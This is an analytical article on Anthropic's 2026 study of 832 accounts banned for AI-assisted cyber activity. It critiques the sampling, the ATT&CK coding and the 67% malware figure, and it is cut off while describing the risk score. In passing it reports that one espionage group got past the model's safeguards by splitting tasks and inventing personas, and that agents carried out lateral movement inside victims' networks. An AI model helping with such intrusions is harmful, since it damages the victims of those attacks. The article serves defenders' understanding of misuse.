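# Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for AI-assisted cyberattack activity

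## What Anthropic published in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used the company's Claude models to develop malware, which is software built to spy on, damage or take over other people's computers. Anthropic matched each account's activity to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour widely used in the security industry, and scored how concerning each account's use of AI was.

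Anthropic published the study in two versions on the same day. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is a short news post with three conclusions and a few figures. The longer research post, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Kyla Guru, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, has the method and most of the numbers. It comes with an interactive map, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, where readers can look up the kinds of attack activity found in the accounts. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI model that Claude is.) Guru and colleagues usually write "actor" to mean one banned account, although one person may hold several accounts and several people may share one.

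The American telecoms company Verizon had already published some of the results in its yearly survey of security breaches, the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). It released the 2026 edition on 19 May, according to its announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). A few pages of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) deal with an earlier cut of Anthropic's data, covering 793 accounts. Guru and colleagues describe that cut as 11 months of data, which they extended to 12 for their own post. Because the two publications rest on nearly the same accounts, agreement between them on a number is not independent confirmation of it.

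### The stages of an attack

Breaking into an organisation's network usually takes many steps. An attacker looks for information about the target, prepares tools, and finds a first way in, for example with a deceptive email (phishing). Once inside, the attacker has to keep that access, find out what the network contains, reach the machines that matter and do whatever the attack was for, which may be stealing data or destroying it. ATT&CK sorts these steps by the attacker's goal, and it calls each goal a tactic. The version that Anthropic used had 14 of them, which MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the catalogue, sets out as columns in this order:

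| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Obtain what the attack needs, such as malware or servers |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Hide, or disable security tools |
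| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn what the network contains |
| Lateral Movement | Get from one machine to others |
| Collection | Gather the data worth taking |
| Command and Control | Direct the compromised machines from outside |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data |

The first two tactics are preparation, and the third, Initial Access, is the break-in. Most of the activity listed below Initial Access in the table is post-compromise, meaning it happens after the attacker gets in, but some of it can happen earlier. MITRE says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the tactics are unordered and that a single intrusion need not include all of them. For example, disguising a malicious file counts as Defense Evasion even if the attacker does it on their own computer, long before touching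 a victim's.

Anthropic's conclusions often refer to "early" and "later" stages of an attack. That ordering comes from the "kill chain", an older way of describing attacks as a series of phases. It is a reasonable way to read the table, and hardly anyone would dispute it for lateral movement or exfiltration. It is much less clear what "early" or "late" would mean for the large Defense Evasion category.

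The table is also slightly out of date because Anthropic used version 18 of ATT&CK. Version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026 and described in its *Updates* (2026) for that month, split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The catalogue now has 15 tactics, one more than the study's 14.

### Reading an ATT&CK label

MITRE defines a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". In MITRE's example, an attacker whose tactic is Credential Access may use the technique of dumping credentials, which means copying stored passwords out of a computer's operating system. A sub-technique is more specific and identifies, for instance, which of the system's password stores the attacker copied.

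Each technique has an ID, and the study's best-known figure is for T1587.001. The T stands for technique, and 1587 is Develop Capabilities, a technique under Resource Development that covers attackers who make their own tools rather than buying, downloading or stealing them. The .001 is its first sub-technique, Malware. According to Anthropic, the user of an account labeled T1587.001 worked on making malicious software. Guru and colleagues put 574 accounts under the parent technique and 560 under the sub-technique.

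MITRE's entry for the malware sub-technique, *Develop Capabilities* (2020), covers complete malicious programs and their components, including backdoors that keep a way into a system open, tools for use after a break-in, the protocols malware uses to communicate with its operator, and infected removable media such as USB sticks. MITRE also notes that much of this work happens out of the target organisation's sight, so defenders can do little to prevent it and may do better to look for the later phases. A company whose model helped to write the code can observe this stage when the eventual victim cannot. This is a good part of why Anthropic's data is interesting to defenders, and also a reason to expect such data to include a lot of code-writing.

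Anthropic recorded an observation each time it matched a piece of an account's activity to a technique. The study contains 13,873 observations, an average of nearly 17 per account. Because an account can appear under many techniques, the percentages for different techniques do not add up to 100.

The labels come from ATT&CK, which MITRE began in 2013 as part of a research project on detecting intruders already inside a corporate network. MITRE wanted a common vocabulary for what well-resourced hacking groups did to Windows systems. The catalogue has since grown to cover cloud services, mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE compiles it mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports and updates it twice a year. According to MITRE's *Get Started*, the matrix documents only behaviour that someone has observed in the real world. New attack methods therefore usually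 appear in ATT&CK some time after attackers start using them.

### Three ways of reaching Claude, and what an agent is

The accounts in the study reached Claude by three routes. The first is Claude.ai, a chat interface where a person types a request and reads the reply. The second is the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its output without a person typing each request. The third is Claude Code, a programming tool that, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of it, reads a project's code, edits files and runs commands. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

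Claude Code is an agent, a term that people in the AI industry use constantly but seldom define. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained about this while attending an Anthropic developer conference, then accepted a definition from Anthropic's Hannah Moran that agents are "models using tools in a loop". Without tools, a language model can only return text. If that text is a computer program, a person has to run it, see what goes wrong and come back with the error message. When the model has tools, the software around it runs the commands it produces and feeds the results back to it.

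Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a user who asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next step, and can link dozens of steps while the user watches, interrupts or does something else. The same loop can just as easily run commands against a network, if the user has supplied the tools and the model complies.

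The software that provides the tools and manages the model's input is the "harness", called "scaffolding" in the study. Claude Code includes one, which users can extend with more tools, and API customers can build their own. How an account accessed Claude is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the work the model did alone.

### The three conclusions

Anthropic's first conclusion is that attackers are using AI in later and riskier stages of their operations. Preparation was still by far the most common use, with 560 accounts developing malware and only 54 (6.5% of the total) using Claude for lateral movement. But Anthropic reports a shift from getting into systems to working inside them between the first and second halves of the year. AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%, while account discovery, finding out which user accounts exist in a compromised system, rose by 8.9%. Over the same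 period, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Working inside a network used to require technical knowledge, but Anthropic thinks AI can now do it for people who lack that knowledge. In their version of this conclusion, Guru and colleagues add that the number of attackers using AI is also growing.

Anthropic's second conclusion is that technical skill, number of techniques and choice of tools, which security teams have traditionally used to identify dangerous attackers, have become weak signs of risk. The least skilled accounts in the data used about 16 distinct techniques on average, only slightly fewer than the roughly 20 used by the most skilled, and the choice between chat, API and Claude Code did not correlate with risk either. The most dangerous attackers were distinguished, according to Anthropic, by orchestration, meaning that they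 built scaffolding that let an agent link the stages of an attack and choose the next step with little human input. The main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, whose operators received the highest possible risk score although they used an unremarkable number of techniques.

This second conclusion is partly a forecast. In the year they studied, Guru and colleagues found that riskier accounts also stood out by asking for hands-on work inside networks. They expect that difference to fade as more attackers ask for such work, and scaffolding to then become what distinguishes riskier accounts.

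Third, Anthropic concludes that ATT&CK has no terms for the behaviour that makes these attackers dangerous. Every one of the 13,873 observations fit an existing category, but the categories don't distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The label Lateral Movement, for example, means that an attacker went from one machine to another, whether a person typed the commands or an agent worked them out and ran them. Verizon mentions that the data include both accounts that had the model write code for a technique and accounts that had it carry the technique out. Guru and colleagues want new categories that cut across the existing ones, for agents that run a whole chain of stages, change course during an attack or select targets without a human decision.

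MITRE has updated ATT&CK on this point since the study appeared. The parent entry for the malware label, *Develop Capabilities*, now includes a line on attackers who use AI for development. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". The study's third conclusion is therefore best read as a statement about version 18.

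### The headline, and the steps behind the number

The day after publication, Blockchain.News ran an article by Lawrence Jengar headlined *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wrote that "560 of the 832 accounts we studied" used AI to write malware. Those accounts were a selected group, all banned for cyber misuse, but the headline applies the percentage to banned accounts in general. The headline also uses the word "cyberattacks", although Anthropic's figure counts only malware writing, which is one kind of preparation for an attack.

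The reliability of the 67.3% figure depends on how Anthropic produced it. The company selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans, summarised what each had done, coded the summaries with ATT&CK labels, and counted the labels. It also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, and based its claim that attackers had become more dangerous on a comparison of scores and labels between the two halves of the year. It examined the espionage campaign separately, as the case that counting techniques could not explain. Outside evidence, including Verizon's records of actual breaches, provides some check on this work. Anthropic has acted on the results by changing its detection systems and opening talks with MITRE. Any bias in the choice of accounts affects every later step, so that choice is the first thing to examine.

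## How the accounts were chosen and their activity coded

Guru and colleagues briefly describe how they built their dataset. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team identified accounts, and the company banned them for breaking the cyber rules in its Usage Policy. The researchers kept only the accounts they knew enough about to match to ATT&CK. For each one, they summarized the activity, extracted the attack techniques described in the summary, and labelled each technique using ATT&CK version 18. Each step loses some information, and in a few cases one can guess which way this biases the results.

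### Who Anthropic could detect

The data include only attackers who used Claude and whom Anthropic noticed. They leave out people who used another company's model or an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it on any suitable computer. No company can ban people from using their own copy of an open-weight model, so someone who wants ransomware and expects to be banned for asking has a reason to use one instead.

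Some attackers who used Claude will have escaped notice, for instance by making each request look harmless. The group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which ran the espionage campaign the company made public in November 2025, tried this. According to MITRE, the group split its attacks into small tasks, worded its prompts to suit and made up personas to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic still found the group, but one that was equally careful and less ambitious would be harder to find.

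It isn't clear how all this affects the 67.3% figure. Malicious code is fairly easy to recognise from the request alone, whereas a command that lists a network's user accounts looks the same whether an intruder or the network's administrator wants it. Detection could therefore overrepresent malware writers relative to intruders working inside networks. But malware writers may find it easier than most to switch to an open-weight model, since they need only the finished code, and this would lower their share of the banned accounts. Guru and colleagues publish nothing that would settle which effect is larger.

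The same problem makes it hard to interpret what the data seem to lack. Guru and colleagues note that several activities typical of real intrusions are less common in the 832 accounts, including attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the system many organisations use to manage their Windows users. The counts would look the same whether attackers rarely ask Claude for help with these or often ask in words that sound like routine administration, and Anthropic misses them.

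### Mistaken bans

Safeguards can also flag people who aren't attackers. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and this work may include writing malware, collecting passwords and evading security software. A tester's requests can match an intruder's word for word. The tester's work is legitimate because the client has given permission, which a model has no good way to check. Anthropic accepts that the two overlap and now sends some of the riskier requests of this kind through a programme that verifies defenders.

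When they explain their risk score, Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical beginner with no malicious intent who is experimenting with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. They want such a case to score above zero because the model has still helped to make something dangerous. They don't claim that any of the 832 accounts fits this example, and they don't estimate how many accounts belonged to testers, students or hobbyists who never had a victim.

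Anthropic does publish how many of its bans users appeal, and how many appeals succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) has the figures for the first half of 2025, and later editions of the same page continue the series. The latest figures from Anthropic, for the first half of 2026, are far higher than the earlier ones:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
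| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 |

About 3% of appeals succeeded in each half of 2025 and about 11% in the first half of 2026, though these rates are approximate because some appeals will concern bans from the previous period. The rates are weak evidence about cyber bans in particular, because no more than about one banned user in 20 appealed, and users whose accounts Anthropic's investigators had examined are presumably less likely to win than those caught by an automatic filter. Still, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so a ban alone is not proof of wrongdoing. Guru and colleagues do not say whether they removed any accounts after a successful appeal.

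### 832 accounts beside the totals

The study covers March 2025 to March 2026, which includes all of the table's middle period and part of the other two. The 832 accounts are equal to fewer than 6 for every 10,000 bans in the middle period alone, and fewer than 1 for every 10,000 bans in all three periods. The true ratio is between these two.

The totals cover violations of every kind, so this is less of a problem for the study than it sounds. Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban include violating the terms of service, creating an account from an unsupported location, and repeatedly violating the Usage Policy, which covers far more than hacking. Most of the 13.5 million bans probably had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The totals also may not be comparable with each other. When Anthropic introduced the figure in the 2025 edition, it mentioned only Usage Policy violations, while the current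 edition also mentions the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Some of the growth could therefore come from counting more kinds of ban.

Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as "just a subset" of those they investigated and banned, but they don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse during the year. The subset could be most of the banned accounts, in which case the selection hardly matters. If it is a small fraction, the way the researchers selected accounts could affect nearly every percentage in the study.

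### What the need for detail does to the sample

Anthropic included an account in the study if it had enough detail about the account's malicious activity. The rule is sensible because coding requires that detail, but it favours accounts with more activity to examine. A user who worked with Claude for weeks leaves much more to code than one who asked for a single malicious script and lost access the same afternoon.

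The sample should therefore contain busier accounts than cyber bans in general. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, and Guru and colleagues remark that such breadth might have pointed to a well-resourced operation five years ago. Some of that breadth probably comes from leaving out the thin cases. The rule may well raise the 67.3% figure for malware development too, because an account with many recorded activities is more likely to include it. It may also help explain why four in five accounts had misused Claude Code. Users of a coding agent are easier to describe in detail because their sessions contain commands, files and error messages, while a chat may contain a single question and answer.

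Someone who opens a new account after every ban can enter the study repeatedly, with much the same activity each time. This would have to happen on a large scale to matter for the headline figure. If 30 of the 560 malware accounts belonged to one group, counting that group once would leave 531 malware accounts out of 803, lowering the share from 67.3% to 66.1%. The shares for rarer activities are much more sensitive. If ten of the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement belonged to one group, counting it once would lower the share from 6.5% to 5.5%. Several people can also share one account, which makes their separate activities look like the work of one versatile attacker.

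### From an account to a list of labels

The researchers coded summaries of the accounts, so an activity that a summary left out could not receive a label. A more detailed summary also makes the attacker look more versatile. A coder would find one technique in a summary saying that a user "built malware", but perhaps four or five if the summary described the same work as building a program that survives a restart, hides from antivirus software and sends files to a remote server.

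The program in the longer summary may also never have run on anybody else's computer, so it is unclear whether a coder should record the theft of files when the user has only written code intended to steal them. Guru and colleagues coded 55.9% of the accounts with T1005, Data from Local System, and take this as a sign that attackers want help harvesting data from compromised systems. Some of those users may have harvested such data, but others may only have written a program to do it. Guru and colleagues do not explain how they coded such cases.

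The 832 accounts have 13,873 observations, an average of 16.7 each, which is very close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account. An observation is probably one technique found in one account, however often the account used it. Someone who wrote a single piece of malware would then count the same as someone who wrote fifty.

The researchers also seem to have counted techniques and their narrower sub-techniques together. They found 482 in total, which they call "sub-techniques" in one place and "techniques" in another. According to MITRE, version 19 of ATT&CK, released five weeks before the study, has 475 sub-techniques in its Enterprise part, which covers office networks and cloud services, and 47 in its part for mobile devices. The 832 accounts are very unlikely to have used nearly all of these, so the 482 almost certainly include both levels. A malware developer may therefore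 have two entries for the same work, one for the parent technique T1587 and one for T1587.001.

All the labels come from version 18, which was not current for most of the year. MITRE's *Version History* dates it from 28 October 2025, after versions 16 and 17. Using a single version was the right choice, because switching versions partway through could have looked like a change in attackers' behaviour. It also means that Anthropic coded or recoded many of the earlier accounts months after the activity took place.

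### How wrong the labels could be

Guru and colleagues do not say who or what did the coding. Claude graded the attackers' technical skill for the risk score, and the number of labels to assign, 13,873, would have made a language model a natural choice here too, but human analysts may have done some or all of the coding. The usual check is to compare the labels with ones that trained analysts assign independently to some of the same texts. Guru and colleagues report neither of the measures this comparison gives, which are precision (the share of the assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the coder found).

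Without those figures, one can still estimate how large the errors would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose only half of the accounts, 416, had really developed malware. To reach 560, a coder who missed none of them would have had to wrongly label 144 of the other 416 accounts, more than a third, as having developed malware. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, unless the coder defined malware very broadly.

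Coding errors can distort the counts for rare labels much more than those for common ones. If a coder added the lateral movement label to just 2% of the accounts that didn't deserve it, 38 real cases would become the 54 in the study. The same error rate would raise a count of 554 malware developers to only 560. Moderate coding errors would therefore have little effect on the figures for the most common activities, but they could seriously distort the small figures for work inside networks, on which the study's more alarming conclusions partly rest.

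### One campaign, coded twice

The GTG-1002 campaign allows a rough test because two organisations have matched it to ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues list 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and describe three of the techniques as typical of hands-on operations: T1021.004 (using the remote-access protocol SSH to reach other machines), T1210 (exploiting a flaw in a remote service) and T1560 (archiving collected data, for example by compressing it). MITRE's own entry for the campaign, C0062, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques but includes none of these three.

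The two lists were based on different evidence. MITRE added C0062 in version 19, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that the entry's description cites only two texts, both published by Anthropic in November 2025. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a machine-readable version of the list, cites one Anthropic report for all 26 entries. Anthropic could draw on the accounts themselves. Guru and colleagues, for instance, describe the agent collecting SSH keys and compressing tens of thousands of stolen records. MITRE's entry does not mention SSH, and it has several labels for collecting the stolen data and taking it out but none for compressing it.

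The most interesting gap in MITRE's list is lateral movement. MITRE mentions it in describing what the attackers did, but the list has neither T1021.004 nor T1210, the two lateral movement techniques that Anthropic names. Perhaps the public report made clear that the attackers had moved between machines but gave too little detail about how. Someone working from MITRE's list could easily have left the study's highest-scoring case out of the group that used Claude for lateral movement.

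A few labels could also differ simply because the catalogue had changed. Guru and colleagues coded under version 18 and MITRE under version 19, for which MITRE added some techniques and withdrew others.

MITRE and Anthropic also followed different coding conventions. MITRE gives the campaign T1588.007, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, because the attackers had obtained access to Claude Code. By that reasoning, all 832 accounts should have the label, which already existed in version 18, and Obtain Capabilities would be the most common technique family in Anthropic's data. The most common is instead Develop Capabilities, at 69%, so Anthropic must have used a narrower rule. MITRE's list has 26 entries, or 22 if one merges each sub-technique into its parent.

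Neither list is necessarily wrong. MITRE took its facts from Anthropic, so the comparison tests only the labelling, and one campaign is too few to give an error rate. But if the same attack can be coded as 22, 26 or 30 techniques, a difference of a few techniques between two accounts means very little, and the total of 13,873 observations should be treated as approximate. Most of the other accounts have no public report that an outsider could use to code them again.

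### What version 19 does to the tables

Guru and colleagues call Defense Evasion the largest tactic in their data, with 84.4% of the accounts. In version 19, MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE defines Stealth as concealment that leaves the victim's security controls alone, such as disguising a file, and Defense Impairment as direct interference with defensive systems, such as disabling a firewall or deleting logs.

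The split also broke up T1562, Impair Defenses, one of the four most common techniques in the study. The software company Elastic has published a guide for customers who need to update their detection rules. As Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains, MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new IDs. The study's main entries under Defense Evasion would end up as follows:

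| Label in version 18 | Share of accounts | Place in version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| T1027, Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% | Stealth |
| T1562, Impair Defenses | 54.9% | Defense Impairment, under T1685 and other new IDs |
| T1055, Process Injection | 30.3% | Stealth |

Anthropic would have to recode the accounts to get exact figures for the two new tactics, but the published shares give minimums. Stealth would include at least the 64.7% of accounts that obfuscated files, and Defense Impairment at least the 54.9% with T1562. Since all of these accounts fall within the original 84.4%, at least 35% of all accounts would fall under both tactics. Stealth might no longer be the largest category, because Resource Development includes at least the 69% of accounts that developed capabilities.

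The new division would make the study easier to interpret. Under version 18, a person who disguises a file on their own computer and a person who switches off a victim's security software both count towards Defense Evasion, although the second is much further into an attack. Version 19 puts them in different columns. Whoever codes the activity would still have to decide how to classify someone who wrote a program for switching off security software but may never have used it.

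Some technique counts would also change. An account with both T1562 and T1562.001 has two labels under version 18 but could have one under version 19, even though its user did the same things. MITRE has since released version 20, which has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise part, up from 222 and 475.

Comparisons over time need care because MITRE reused an ID. TA0005 used to mean Defense Evasion and now means Stealth. Elastic warns its customers that a search for TA0005 can return a mix of old alerts with the first meaning and new alerts with the second. Anyone who compares Anthropic's 84.4% with a later figure for TA0005 could also mix the two meanings. The later figure could be much lower even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

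## What the 67% figure counts

Of the 832 accounts in the study, 560 (67.3%) had at least one observation of T1587.001, ATT&CK's label for developing malware. Another 14 had the parent label, T1587 (Develop Capabilities), but not the malware one, which brings the parent's total to 574 accounts, or 69%. The parent technique also covers exploits and self-made certificates, so the users of those 14 accounts had presumably built something of that kind.

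"Malware" is a broad word here. MITRE's real-world examples range from NotPetya, a destructive program by the Russian hacking group Sandworm Team, to existing remote-access programs that another group only customised. One example is mostly Python scripts that did much the same job as Salesforce's own data-loading tool. Guru and colleagues give examples of what accounts under the parent technique were building. Some are plainly malicious, such as code that injects itself into other programs. Others are scripts that manage accounts automatically or evade canvas fingerprinting, which websites use to recognise a returning browser. These scripts sound more like a spammer's or fraudster's tools than malware in the everyday sense. Unless very few people built such scripts, either those people nearly always wrote other malware too, or Anthropic counted some of the scripts as malware.

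### What it is not a percentage of

All 832 accounts in the sample used Claude, and Anthropic selected them because it had banned them for malicious cyber activity. The 67% figure counts the 560 accounts with the malware label, so the headline that 67% of banned accounts used AI for cyberattacks is misleading. The other 272 accounts misused Claude in other ways. At least 142 of them, more than half, have some label under Defense Evasion, because 702 accounts do and at most 560 of those are malware accounts.

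The share of all bans that were for cyberattacks is unknown, because Anthropic publishes the total number of bans, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, but not the number of cyber bans. The share of malware developers among cyber bans is also unknown, because the 832 accounts are a subset selected for detail. If they were half of all cyber bans, the true share could be anywhere from 34%, if nobody in the other half had developed malware, to 84%, if everybody had. It is probably much closer to 67% than to either extreme, but a statistical margin of error can't account for the difference because Anthropic did not choose the accounts at random.

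The figure also doesn't measure how many Claude users are attackers, because its denominator is the 832 banned accounts rather than all Claude accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone, so at least that many have existed, and the 560 are fewer than one in 20,000 of them. That fraction isn't an estimate of how many users write malware, as it leaves out everyone Anthropic missed or didn't include. Nor can one conclude from the 67% that two thirds of malware authors use AI, since many of them may never have opened a Claude account.

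Finally, 560 is the number of accounts, not attacks. One user may have infected hundreds of computers and another none. In the note on their risk score, Guru and colleagues discuss an attacker who clearly means harm and has produced working malware but, as far as anyone can tell, has not deployed it. They want their score to catch such people early, which is sensible for a company trying to prevent attacks. They don't say how many of the 560 accounts fit this description, so the number of attacks could be well below or well above 560.

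*What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026), an article for the security company Vectra AI, concludes that AI "is mostly used to get in, and it is working". Anthropic's percentages can't support the claim that it is working, because they count what people worked on with Claude and don't record whether the resulting malware got past anyone's defences.

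### The rest of the profile

Guru and colleagues give account counts for capability development, malware, lateral movement and remote services. The other counts below are calculated from each activity's percentage.

| Activity | ATT&CK label | Accounts | Share of 832 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any defence evasion | Whole tactic | 702 | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities of any kind | T1587 | 574 | 69.0% |
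| Developing malware | T1587.001 | 560 | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or information | T1027 | 538 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from local systems | T1005 | 465 | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | T1562 | 457 | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into other processes | T1055 | 252 | 30.3% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | Two tactics | 187 | 22.5% |
| Any lateral movement | Whole tactic | 54 | 6.5% |
| Remote services such as SSH | T1021 | Fewer than 12 | Under 1.5% |

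Only 272 accounts lack the malware label, so at least 430 of the 702 accounts with a Defense Evasion label must also have it. At least three quarters of the malware developers therefore also worked on avoiding detection.

In ATT&CK, the "local system" is the compromised computer, which an intruder searches for files worth stealing. Guru and colleagues read "local systems" that way. The term is easy to misread, though, and Cardiet and colleagues take the 55.9% to mean pulling data from the attacker's own systems. They list the technique among those that a victim's network can't reveal.

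The 22.5% for privilege escalation and impact is harder to interpret because Guru and colleagues don't make clear whether an account needed one of the two tactics or both. If one was enough, the number doesn't fit with the row above it. ATT&CK version 18 lists process injection under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, because injecting code into another program can serve either purpose. If Anthropic had counted it under both, at least 30.3% of the accounts would have a Privilege Escalation label. So Anthropic probably assigned each technique to a single tactic and put process injection under Defense Evasion. That avoids double counting, but it makes gaining higher permissions look rarer than it would under MITRE's scheme.

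Much of this profile is ordinary programming, which may surprise readers who know the subject from published case studies. Anthropic describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. The 832 accounts are also a selected group, but Anthropic didn't select them for being remarkable, so they are a better guide to typical cases.

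### Counting accounts and counting observations

Lateral movement appears in the study with two percentages, 6.5% and 0.7%. The first is a share of accounts (54 of 832), and the second is a share of observations (about 97 of 13,873), so the 54 accounts averaged slightly fewer than two lateral movement labels each. About one attacker in 15 had used Claude for this, but someone who saw only the 0.7% might think it was fewer than one in a hundred.

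The meaning of the 0.7% depends on what an observation is. It is probably one pairing of an account with a technique, though this is an inference, as Guru and colleagues don't define the term. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, and it lies between the average numbers of techniques that Anthropic reports for the least skilled accounts (about 16) and the most skilled (about 20). Guru and colleagues call the observations "actions" in one place, which could mean that every repetition counts. But the average would then surely be far higher, because a person who develops malware with a coding agent does the same few things over and over.

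If the inference is right, an account can add at most one observation to any given technique, so no technique can exceed 832 of the 13,873 observations, or 6%. Malware development's count of 560 is 67.3% of the accounts but only 4% of the observations.

A tactic's share of observations depends partly on how many techniques MITRE divides it into. Guru and colleagues count 64 under Defense Evasion, half of which they found in the accounts, while Lateral Movement has only about ten. An attacker who hides in five different ways adds five observations to Defense Evasion, but there are fewer ways to add five to Lateral Movement.

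This weakens one of Guru and colleagues' arguments about the later stages of attacks. They add up the observation shares of four tactics: 2.8% each for impact and exfiltration, 2.4% for privilege escalation and 0.7% for lateral movement. They point out that the total, 8.7%, is smaller than the share for defense evasion alone. They are probably right that AI use was less common in these stages, but the difference is less extreme in the account figures. Privilege escalation and impact together make up 5.2% of observations but involve 22.5% of accounts. The account figures also measure what most readers want to know, which is how many attackers used AI for a given purpose.

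In Verizon's earlier cut of the data, phishing makes up 44% of AI-assisted initial access. This is a percentage of the 837 initial access labels, not the 793 accounts, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the accounts used Claude for phishing.

Other AI companies' data may use yet another unit. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which draws on incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security firm Mandiant, sorts more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use by attack phase. Though similar in size, that total may not be comparable to Anthropic's 13,873, because if each attempt is an instance, one persistent user could account for hundreds of them. The framework also uses the incident data and experts' estimates of what each phase costs to find bottlenecks, stages that are especially hard for attackers, rather than treating frequency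 as a measure of importance. By that standard, helping a few accounts with a difficult stage could matter more than helping hundreds with an easy one.

Because the labels don't separate writing code for a technique from carrying it out, some of the 54 accounts labeled for lateral movement may have written a program that spreads between machines without ever entering a victim's network. Fewer than 12 accounts are labeled for remote services, the most familiar way of moving around a network by hand. If that number covers all remote services, at least 43 of the 54 have the lateral movement label for something else.

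### Why preparation dominates

About ten times as many accounts have a malware label as have a lateral movement label. The simplest explanation is that attackers mostly want code. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a programming tool, so a lot of programming is to be expected. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a non-Anthropic study of AI use among cybercriminals, gives this explanation some support. It found that until the end of 2025 AI mainly replaced copying and pasting code, checking for errors and consulting cheat sheets. Its findings are about criminals' habits in general, so gaps in Anthropic's detection can't explain them. But most of that work was generic software development, and the study doesn't show that people wanted malware in particular.

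Preparation could also dominate because a provider can recognise it more easily than work inside a network, so people who used Claude only for the latter may be missing from the sample. But this can't be the whole explanation. Once Anthropic had noticed an account for its malware, investigators could examine the rest of its activity, and at least 506 of the 560 malware accounts still have no lateral movement label. If malware developers had regularly gone on to use Claude inside their victims' networks, more of these accounts should have that label. Investigators may have missed some harmless-looking commands even in these accounts, but they would have had to miss a great many to explain so few labels.

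A third possibility is that attackers handled the later stages without Claude. They could have worked by hand, used ready-made hacking software, or run a model on their own machines, where no provider monitors its use. Cardiet and colleagues expect more attackers to choose self-hosted models as providers' safeguards improve. If that happens, Anthropic's data will cover less of attackers' AI use, and the part it covers may be less typical.

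An account can also stop at malware for more mundane reasons. Many people who write malware presumably never break into anything. Anthropic may have banned others before they got that far, since it bans people for developing malware even if they haven't used it.

The published counts show that at least some attackers used Claude for more than preparation, since the operators of the November 2025 espionage campaign had it working inside their victims' networks. But the counts don't distinguish between attackers who never got into a network, those who got in and continued with other tools, and those who were banned too early to use Claude for lateral movement. In all three cases, the account has a malware label and no lateral movement label.

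Anthropic could partly settle this by publishing how long each account was active and when each label first applied, which it presumably has on record. If most of the malware accounts lasted only a few days, early bans would be a likely reason for the missing later stages. If most ran for months without any sign of work inside a network, it would be more likely that their users never got in or did that work elsewhere.

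## How each account's risk was scored

Anthropic gave each of the 832 accounts a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), because a count of labels does little to distinguish a person who wrote one crude program and never used it from a group that broke into a government network. The study's claims about which attackers are dangerous, and about how that changed over the year, are mostly claims about this score.

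### What goes into the score

ARiES is the sum of three parts. Guru and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Part | Points | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the malicious intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence about the account, and its efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model can help with the harm requested, and the interface, with the API and coding agents such as Claude Code scoring highest |
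| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

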